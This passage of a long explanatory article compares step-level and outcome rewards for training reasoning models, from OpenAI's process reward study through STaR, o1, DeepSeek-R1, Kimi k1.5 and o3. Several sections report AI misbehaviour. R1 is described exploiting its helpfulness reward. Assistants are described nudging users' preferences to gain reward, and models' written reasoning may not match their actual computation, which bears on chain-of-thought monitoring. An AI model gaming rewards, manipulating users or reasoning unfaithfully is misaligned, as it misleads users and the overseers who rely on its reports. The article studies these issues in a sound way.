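The large PRM also did better than the alternatives on 234 questions from exams released too late to be in the training data. With 100 samples per question, it chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The PRM beat both on every exam, while the ORM did worse than majority voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams and beat it overall only because of the competition mathematics questions.

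### Why the two studies disagreed

Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with DeepMind mainly to the amount of step-level data. In their small-scale experiment, a few step-level labels did about as well as many outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind had made. Step-level supervision did better when they had as many step-level labels as outcome labels.

That fits their results, but they had also changed the base model and the problems. A later experiment suggests that difficulty also mattered. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, trained PRMs and ORMs for both datasets and used them to choose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On GSM8K, the PRM scored 93.2% and the ORM 91.8%. On 500 MATH problems, the PRM scored 44.5% and the ORM 40.4%. The researchers suggest that an ORM works well on GSM8K because its solutions have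 fewer steps. Scores above 90% also left less room for a PRM to show an advantage.

A limitation that matters more for the later history is that the OpenAI study did not train the generator with reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues describe such training as a natural next step outside the scope of their work. Their reward models only ranked solutions that the fixed generator could already write, so accuracy could not exceed the share of problems for which at least one sample was right.

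Reinforcement learning would have changed the generator, making it more likely to write whatever the PRM scored highly. If the PRM tends to miss counting errors like the one in Alice and Bob's problem, training could make such errors more common. The study never used its PRM to train the generator. OpenAI and DeepSeek later did train their generators with reinforcement learning to make o1 and R1, so the 78.2% result is not direct evidence of whether step-level rewards would have worked better for them than outcome rewards.

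Lightman and colleagues also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. Their PRM was better at finding right answers, but they did not report trace error, so we don't know how much the reasoning behind those answers improved, if at all.

### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. Developers under pressure to release the most capable model may skip a method with a high tax. Lightman and colleagues argued that step-level supervision has a negative tax, since it improved performance and they considered it safer.

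They argue that step-level supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, which is more likely to be understandable. Outcome supervision uses results as a stand-in for good behaviour, which leaves room for reward hacking. Uesato and colleagues had made a related argument about assistants that interact with the same user many times. If developers reward total satisfaction, the assistant can earn more reward by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action by itself, a later change in the user's preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it.

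OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limits the claim of a negative alignment tax to mathematics. But it says the method "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that humans endorse, which the experiment did not do. The human labels trained the judge, and the model that wrote the solutions received no reward for its steps. A LessWrong link post with the same title objected that the results were about capabilities and supported the safety claim only by analogy.

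The objection is fair. The experiment tested only the part of the claim about performance, and that comparison left out the work of labeling. The group collected more than a million step-level labels, including those they later discarded, while a program can produce outcome labels for MATH with almost no human work. They reply that most important problems won't have answers a program can check, and that a person judging whether a whole solution is right must look for its first mistake anyway, so a step-level label takes about as much work as an outcome label. If so, step-level labels add little work on the problems where people would most want to supervise the reasoning.

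*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, another LessWrong post, predicts that the tax for very powerful systems would be very large rather than negative, and possibly infinite, meaning that an AI trained this way could not do anything of significance. The post addresses a different proposal, from Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI may think privately for hours and a person then judges its proposed action before it is carried out. Its author expects powerful AI to come from a kind of reinforcement learning that resembles learning in the brain, and accepts that the conclusion may not apply to language models. The post therefore doesn't contradict the MATH result, but it does show that the result comes from a system very different from those the safety argument is ultimately about.

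One of its objections, which applies more widely, is that a person can inspect each step but not the process that produced it. Approving every step therefore does not guarantee that the AI chose the steps for the reasons it gives. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with written reasoning, since most of a language model's computation happens inside the network and need not match the text.

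### Step labels without human labellers

Human labels were expensive, so other researchers generated labels automatically. Shao and colleagues, some of whom worked at DeepSeek, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they had a language model, called the completer, finish the solution from there several times, and checked each final answer against the known one.

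If c of a step's N continuations reach the right answer, the step's soft label is c/N. Its hard label is 1 if c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. If two of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. The group trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly because they were easier to use with standard software.

With four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with the researchers' own judgments on 86% of 160 steps from GSM8K, but more continuations made agreement worse. A completer sometimes reaches the right answer despite a bad step, and a single success is enough for the step to be labeled "good". If the completer recovers from a particular mistake 10% of the time, the mistake has a 34% chance of being labeled "good" with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight.

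Generating a separate set of continuations for every step takes a lot of computation. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced it with OmegaPRM. The method begins at the midpoint of a wrong solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, the first mistake probably comes later, and if none does, it probably comes earlier. The program then repeats the test on the half that contains the mistake. A 16-step solution needs about four tests this way instead of sixteen.

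OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations in a tree and searches them for mistakes. It chooses which to search using a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which expands a tree of partial solutions based on estimates of how promising each branch is. With the same amount of computation, it produced 75 times as many labels as testing every step. Luo and colleagues trained their PRM on 1.5 million of these labels.

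With this PRM, Google's Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of the 500 MATH problems, up from 51%. Most of the gain came from taking a plain majority vote over 64 solutions, which reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes with the PRM added the other 2.2 points. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K added only 0.4 points, though those labels describe GPT-4's solutions, and a PRM may learn less from another model's mistakes.

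These methods label every step, but they derive the labels entirely from checking final answers. Luo and colleagues say their method needs problems with known answers, which rules out open-ended tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also describes such labels as still anchored to the final target.

The soft label is close to what an ORM is trained to predict. DeepMind's ORM learned to predict, at each step, whether one particular continuation had reached the right answer. A soft label averages the outcomes of several continuations from the same step, so it is a less noisy measure of the same thing, the chance of reaching the right answer. If the completer wrote solutions in the same way as the original model, and there were unlimited data, an ORM and a PRM trained on soft labels would learn the same function.

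A step's chance of success doesn't always match whether the step is correct. In the apple problem from the first section, a completer given "23 − 20 = 4" may correct the error and still answer 9, so the wrong step would get a good label. A correct step in a very hard problem can also get a bad label because the completer is too weak to finish the solution.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training PRMs on labels from different sources and testing them in two ways. The first test used each PRM to pick the best of eight solutions to problems from seven test sets. The second, ProcessBench, tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if a PRM does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

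| Source of the step labels | Labelled samples | Best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| A language model asked to check each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at finding mistakes, even though it had the fewest training samples. But the four PRMs were almost equally good at picking solutions, and none beat a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%. A PRM can do well at best-of-N by giving high scores to solutions that are likely to end in the right answer, even if some of their steps are wrong. Most of the earlier studies judged their PRMs by the final answers they selected, so their results should be treated with caution too.

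Shao and colleagues also used their PRM as the reward in reinforcement learning, which the OpenAI study had left out. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model that they had fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Rewarding each step raised its single-answer accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewarding whole solutions with an ORM raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

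So step-level rewards had a modest advantage over a learned outcome reward, at least for a small model trained briefly. But the PRM became less useful as the model improved. Before reinforcement learning, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions gave 37.3% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Afterwards, the PRM gave 41.1% and majority voting gave 42.3%. The group suspects that the PRM was no longer strong enough to judge the model it had helped to train. They left repeated rounds of training to future work, and did not try the same algorithm with a plain answer checker as the reward. DeepSeek later tried PRMs, in what *ToolRM* (2025) describes as failed attempts, and then built R1 mainly around answer checkers.

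## How o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained on final answers

Training a model to reason by checking only its final answers predates o1. In March 2022, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues) described a simple version, eight months before DeepMind's researchers compared step-level and outcome feedback. The STaR method used a language model, thousands of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples.

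### STaR

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", repeats four steps:

1. Given the worked examples as a prompt, the model writes its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer and discards the rest.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the attempts they kept.
4. The fine-tuned model attempts the questions again, which produces the next training set.

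The cycle continues until accuracy stops improving. Nobody checks the reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues show that this is roughly a form of reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. If the model answers question x with reasoning r and answer ŷ, and the right answer is y, the expected number of right answers J has the gradient

∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x)],

where 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong attempts therefore drop out of the sum, just as they drop out of the training set. With the 16 attempts at the apple problem in the first section, STaR would train on the four right ones and ignore the other twelve. The update with a baseline described there also makes the twelve wrong attempts less likely.

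The model learns nothing from questions it never solves, so progress eventually stalls. To get around this, the group gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked it to write reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had found it unaided.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning on bare answers, and 72.5% after STaR. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on bare answers. On GSM8K, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy from 3.1% to only 10.7%. The hints added 3.7 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K.

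STaR needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. The older GPT-2 could not begin improving even on arithmetic. STaR also works badly where guessing is easy. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, and the filter keeps whatever reasoning preceded a correct guess. Some of this reasoning merely repeated the question, asserting that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it. Sampling more varied attempts made this problem worse, and in arithmetic the written working eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

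### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In its September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. OpenAI wrote that the model learned through this training to recognise and correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one was failing.

In the announcement's main quantitative result, o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think about each problem. The charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along that axis multiplies the computation by the same factor. An early version, o1-preview, solved 44.6% of the 2024 AIME problems with one sample per problem, about 30 percentage points below o1's score.

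OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time limit as the human contestants. For each of the six problems, the system wrote many programs and submitted 50, chosen using the public tests, further tests the model had written, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, and OpenAI estimates that choosing at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, enough for a gold medal. The human-designed selection procedure therefore added an estimated 57 points under contest rules, but it mattered much less once the model could submit almost everything it wrote.

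OpenAI did not specify the reward, learning algorithm, base model or training data for o1, and it did not say that it had rewarded the model only for right final answers. It had published its study of step-level supervision the year before. The function that ranked 1,000 samples on AIME could have been a PRM, an ORM or something else. The Alignment Forum post *o1 a technical primer* interprets the announcement as describing a model that searches implicitly within its chain of thought, with no separate search algorithm. This interpretation is plausible, but the post acknowledges that outsiders don't know exactly how o1 works.

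OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. One reason it gave was competitive advantage, presumably because rivals could have trained their own models on the originals. Another was that developers might one day monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, for example. OpenAI argued that this would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, so developers could not train the chain of thought to comply with policies or please users. The announcement contains few other clues about what the reward left out.

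### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes much of what OpenAI withheld. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters.

Each question went into a short template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant is supposed to think first and then answer, putting the thinking in one pair of tags and the answer in another. The template doesn't mention subproblems, checking or alternative approaches.

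The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. The accuracy reward came from answer checkers. For maths problems, the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning inside the thinking tags. Neither part depended on whether the reasoning was correct.

DeepSeek lists about 26,000 maths problems for its reinforcement learning, along with programming problems, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. The puzzles include the Game of 24, the main demonstration of Tree of Thoughts. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

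In each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, and the program scored all 512. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024, then compared each solution with the others for the same question. If the G solutions to a question have rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

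where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that there are four solutions and only the first is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The right solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If all four follow the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.

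Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to unusual results. If only one of 16 solutions is right, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.26. If only one is wrong, the signs are reversed.

When every solution to a question earns the same reward, each reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves. If it solves a question once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 solutions has about a 15% chance of containing a right answer. Developers therefore have to find problems of suitable difficulty, even though they don't have to show the model how to solve them.

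GRPO also limits how much the model changes in one update. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the solution's new probability to its old one, and caps the benefit from moving that ratio too far from 1. A small penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

The usual alternative to GRPO was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which normally trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the final reward from a partial solution. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's soft labels does something similar. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's report, gives two reasons for avoiding a value model. It is usually about as large as the model it helps to train, so it adds a lot of computation. Predicting the reward is also especially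 hard for long chains of thought, because the reasoning model may later retract what it has just written. In a test on MATH with a smaller model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after tuning. The case for GRPO therefore seems to rest more on lower compute and convenience than on better results.

### What changed during the training

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average single-sample accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote raised the final figure to 86.7%. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

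The batch size implies about 5.3 million sampled solutions. Lightman and colleagues had collected 800,000 human labels for their PRM, but DeepSeek could score every solution with a program. DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each processor. This estimate excludes the cost of the base model and of developing the method.

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer, although the reward was not based on length. The model used the extra text to check its work and explore alternatives. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one solution from an intermediate version, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag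 here", then starts to re-evaluate its steps.

Word counts show that the model's style changed, but not that the added reflection caused the gain in accuracy. DeepSeek's developers also influenced the length directly by cutting solutions off at 32,768 tokens, then doubling the limit at step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped.

DeepSeek gives several reasons for starting without human demonstrations. Demonstrations are expensive to collect, and a model trained to copy them may do no better than the people who wrote them. They also tend to leave out the reflection and checking that a model could learn from, since people usually write up a solution after they have found it. R1-Zero's results show that demonstrations were unnecessary at this stage, at least with this base model. DeepSeek does not report a matching run that began with human-written solutions, so the results don't show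 whether demonstrations would have done harm.

The base model's pretraining data already contained a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by those models. It says this exposure to reasoning let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, it saw no meaningful gains on AIME.

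### How people shaped the released model

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It also performed poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand curated examples, which it calls cold-start data. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as a guide, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred reasoning that began by understanding the problem and then included reflection and verification. It also preferred the first-person singular, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we".

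DeepSeek says it did this mainly to benefit users. It warns that the vivid style may inspire more trust than it should, since it mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers. The solutions originally came from a model trained on final answers, but people had edited their style, so R1's chains of thought are not purely a record of what reinforcement learning discovered.

The second stage was reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent, whereas language mixing gradually got worse without it. The reward left maths scores about the same but lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss because the reward made the reasoning more readable.

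The third stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. To produce roughly 600,000 of them, the second-stage model wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek discarded any that were wrong, mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. This is close to a single round of STaR on a much larger scale. Like Zelikman and colleagues, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again instead of continuing with the latest version. The other 200,000 or so examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

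The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Answer checkers still scored the reasoning tasks, but learned reward models scored how helpful and harmless the responses to general requests were. DeepSeek used these reward models only in the final 400 steps, because with longer training R1 learned to exploit the helpfulness reward. Its reward kept rising while its performance on programming-contest problems fell.

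The table gives DeepSeek's scores, in percent, after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over a reference model's.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
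| R1, stage 1 | Curated examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | 800,000 supervised examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1, released | Mixed reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

After this extra work, the released model scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and 9.3 points lower on CNMO. The human shaping therefore cannot explain much of its strength in competition mathematics. The later stages did far more to improve results on user preferences and probably helped with programming, but they included more reinforcement learning as well as more human influence.

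R1's rewards depended on more than outcomes. The helpfulness model scored only the summary that users see, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the harmlessness model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought. The language reward also applied to the chain of thought. OpenAI had advised against this kind of training, arguing that it could make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. But none of these rewards specified how R1 should divide a problem or indicated whether a step was mathematically correct.

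### Where the method needs a reliable checker

DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on a reliable reward. It found two kinds of check robust enough for its purposes: fixed rules, and a language model that compares an answer with a known reference. The language model works best when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence, and much less well for long or open-ended writing, where correctness is partly a matter of judgment. For tasks with no reliable signal, DeepSeek used human annotation to create supervised training examples and ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

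Even a fixed rule can take work to build. DeepSeek collected more than 7,000 programming problems from two contest sites whose original tests were not public, so it had a language model write programs that generated candidate tests. It then threw out tests that known correct programs failed and kept those that caught known incorrect ones. People designed this supervision too, but it checks the model's results rather than its reasoning.

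A checker also has to be fast. Software engineering tasks come with tests, but the tests take so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on these tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model without the long reasoning training.

Outcome rewards can also give a model too little information about how to find an answer, even when the answer is easy to check. *LongR* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long documents, cites work that found only limited gains from outcome rewards alone on such tasks.

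### DeepSeek's failed attempts with PRMs and tree search

DeepSeek tried two of the older methods early in the project and reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that neither worked well enough to keep. Its researchers knew PRMs well, since two of R1's core contributors, Shao and Xu, had worked on Math-Shepherd.

DeepSeek objects to PRMs first because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. OpenAI's 2023 rule of one step per line works better for school mathematics than for a long chain of thought that wanders and backtracks. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct. DeepSeek found that automatic labels might not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive to produce at scale. Finally, DeepSeek says that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it in response takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

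DeepSeek agrees that PRMs rank finished solutions well and can help guide a search, which fits OpenAI's 2023 result. But it says their benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation.

The claim that a PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking is probably too strong. DeepSeek's helpfulness model was also vulnerable to reward hacking, and DeepSeek limited the problem by using the model only briefly, at the end of training. Something similar might have worked for a PRM, and Math-Shepherd's PRM had improved a small model through reinforcement learning. But a reward that is safe for only a few hundred steps can't be used throughout a run as long as R1-Zero's, which took 10,400 steps, so the objection is stronger for long runs.

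The other failed method was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which DeepSeek used in a way modelled on AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. AlphaGo used its search results to improve both the value model, which evaluated positions, and the part of the program that proposed moves. DeepSeek tried to create the same cycle for text. It prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, searched over those steps using a pre-trained value model, and then trained both models on the questions and the answers the search found.

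One problem was that the number of possible continuations grows far faster than in chess. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model can choose among many thousands of tokens at every point. DeepSeek limited how many times the search could extend each partial solution, but the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that looked better than similar ones but were not the best available.

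The other problem was the value model, which guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces. DeepSeek found it hard to train one that judged partial solutions finely enough. Without a value model that kept improving, the cycle did not produce the repeated gains AlphaGo had achieved. DeepSeek concludes that MCTS can help a finished model answer questions if it has a good pre-trained value model, but that using MCTS to improve a model repeatedly remains a major challenge.

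DeepSeek says before both accounts that its failures do not mean these methods can't produce good reasoning models. The caveat is justified, since the report gives no scores for either attempt and does not say how large the models were or how long the team kept trying. Readers can't tell whether the PRM run did slightly worse than the one with answer checks or failed completely.

### Kimi k1.5

In the same month that DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a similar approach. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results from reinforcement learning without MCTS, value models or PRMs. As in R1-Zero's training, the reward for a problem was 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not.

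They add an argument against step-level judgments that DeepSeek does not make. Penalising a wrong step may discourage exploration, because a model can learn something useful by making a mistake, noticing it and recovering. Neither DeepMind's step labels nor OpenAI's multiplied step scores let a solution regain credit after a major mistake, so training a model to maximise such a score would do little to encourage the self-correction that appeared in R1-Zero. With labels based on continuations, a mistake lowers the score only as much as it reduces the chance of eventual success, but the model is still penalised for the detour.

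The argument is reasonable, but Du and colleagues did not test it by adding a PRM to their own training. Discouraging detours could also help. DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes reasons far too long about simple questions, and an outcome reward gives a correct answer the same credit no matter how much of the reasoning was unnecessary.

Before reinforcement learning, Du and colleagues at Moonshot fine-tuned their model on a small set of examples built to show habits such as planning and reflection, a step DeepSeek omitted for R1-Zero. They therefore cannot credit those habits to the outcome reward alone, so R1-Zero is better evidence that such habits can develop without examples chosen to teach them.

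The group also removed questions that a model could easily guess, to guard against the lucky answers that had been a problem for STaR. DeepSeek, by contrast, used 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess would earn the accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. DeepSeek does not report how often R1-Zero reached right answers through bad reasoning, the trace error that Uesato and colleagues had measured.

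Moonshot also used a learned model to check whether each answer matched the reference, because equivalent maths answers can look different. In spot checks, a model that wrote out its reasoning first was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for one that gave its verdict directly. So "no reward model" here means that no model graded the reasoning steps. Checking whether two short expressions are equal is a much narrower task than judging an argument, and presumably leaves less room for reward hacking.

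### What developers' accounts can establish

R1-Zero learned to solve most AIME problems without step labels, external search or demonstrations to imitate. Strong mathematical reasoning therefore requires none of these if the base model is capable enough and a program can check the answers. DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero and R1, so outsiders can test the models themselves.

Testing whether outcome rewards are better than step-level rewards would take an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient and keeps the others fixed. Researchers would train the same base model on the same questions with the same amount of computation, once with an answer checker and once with a PRM. DeepSeek published an ablation of its language reward but not this one. Du and colleagues published ablations of their learning algorithm, the order of their training questions and the size of the model,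 but none involving PRMs or MCTS. DeepSeek reports that majority voting over GPT-4o's answers falls far short of R1, but this compares two different models.

That two companies independently chose answer checks over PRMs and tree search is some evidence for answer checks, since both had strong commercial reasons to use whatever worked and DeepSeek had tried both alternatives. But both teams were working after o1's announcement, which had already made simple reinforcement learning on a chain of thought look promising, and a team that expects one method to win may not spend long fixing another. The practical obstacles they describe, such as expensive labels and unreliable judges, are reasons to avoid PRMs at a given time and budget, and could matter less with better judges.

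Accounts of this kind can also be hard to check in detail. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or about 333,000 questions in total. DeepSeek says this covered its question set 1.6 times, which implies a set of roughly 208,000. But the reasoning questions it lists add up to fewer than 90,000. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a different set of questions for R1-Zero, but the report doesn't give one. This matters because a fair comparison would have to hold the data fixed, among other things.

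## Direct comparisons of hand-structured methods with reasoning models

The main published comparisons do not hold both the base model and the amount of computation fixed, but they can still show how much of a hand-structured method remains useful once a model has learned to reason at length.

### Medprompt and o1-preview

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft got state-of-the-art results on medical exam questions from GPT-4, a general-purpose model, with a prompting method called Medprompt. It has three parts:

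1. A program searches a pool of solved questions for the ones most similar to the new question and puts them in the prompt as examples.
2. Each example includes a chain of thought that GPT-4 wrote itself. The researchers removed any example where GPT-4 had reached the wrong answer.
3. The model answers the question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. Shuffling offsets the model's slight preference for options in certain positions.

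A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) compared Medprompt with o1-preview in *From Medprompt to o1*. Several of them had created Medprompt, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance, though one of Medprompt's creators, Scott Mayer McKinney, worked at OpenAI. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, the original GPT-4 scored 78.9% with a plain prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% with Medprompt. o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain prompt and no examples, making fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

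The group also made a test from 275 questions in Japan's 2024 medical licensing exam. Medprompt scored 92.7% and o1-preview 98.2%. The exam took place after o1-preview's knowledge cutoff, so memorised questions probably don't explain the difference.

Training a model to reason did not help equally on all medical questions. Medprompt still beat o1-preview on one of six medical subtests of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, scoring 95.8% to 93.6% on clinical knowledge. It lost most of the other five by less than two points. On the last part of an official practice exam for US doctors, o1-preview (80.7%) did no better than the original GPT-4 with a plain prompt (81.3%).

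Nori and colleagues then tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Adding five solved examples to the prompt significantly lowered its accuracy on MedQA, and across all the benchmarks such examples were neutral or harmful on average. The group suggests that the examples may have confused the model. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Voting over several answers with shuffled options, which combines the model's answers without changing how it reasons, helped on every benchmark.

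Voting over several answers was expensive. For the whole of MedQA, GPT-4o with a few examples cost about $5 and scored about 88%, GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 and scored about 92%, and a vote over five o1-preview answers cost about $500 and scored about 96%. The main results give o1-preview the same 96% with a plain prompt, so the paper's figures are inconsistent on how much the vote added. Someone with a limited budget in late 2024 could sensibly have chosen GPT-4o with Medprompt. But o1-preview was cheaper and more accurate than Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo, the model that had set the earlier record.

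The scores also depend on the underlying model. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o raised Medprompt's score by about two points with no change to the method. OpenAI has not disclosed o1-preview's base model, so some of o1-preview's remaining lead could also come from a stronger base model.

### Hand-written selection in o1-ioi, and o3 without it

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly compares o3, the successor to o1, with o1-ioi, the system OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

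o1-ioi used an elaborate procedure to select which programs to submit. OpenAI's researchers divided each problem into the subtasks listed in the contest's scoring guide, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote code to generate 256 random test inputs and check that they were valid. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all the inputs. It ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned scoring function with penalties for failed tests, using weights the researchers had tuned by simulating earlier olympiads. It then submitted the top-ranked programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest subtask.

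For o3, the researchers dropped nearly all of this. They gave the model each problem whole, sampled 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 that took the model the most computation to produce. A gold medal required about 360 of a possible 600 points.

| System | Submissions per problem | Selection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | Random (OpenAI's estimate) | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 |
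| o1-ioi | 10,000 | None | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation, out of 1,024 | 395.64 |

o3 scored higher with 50 submissions than o1-ioi had with 10,000, but a person still chose the rule for picking those 50 programs from 1,024. The main results include no score for o3 with 50 randomly chosen programs, which would have shown how much the rule contributed.

Ratings on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, make it easier to separate the effects of training and selection. OpenAI simulated contests there and rated o1 at 1673. Further reinforcement learning on programming raised the rating to 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. For the same model, hand-written selection therefore added 407 points, about three times as much as the extra training, and most of those points came from the public-test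 filter. An early version of o3 reached 2724.

OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning alone can replace hand-written strategies. The results support this for a model with enough training, but they don't show that training is the better use of a given amount of computation, because OpenAI trained o3 with significantly more computation than o1. Also, o1-ioi competed live at the IOI, whereas OpenAI tested o3 retrospectively, using a later version trained on more recent data.

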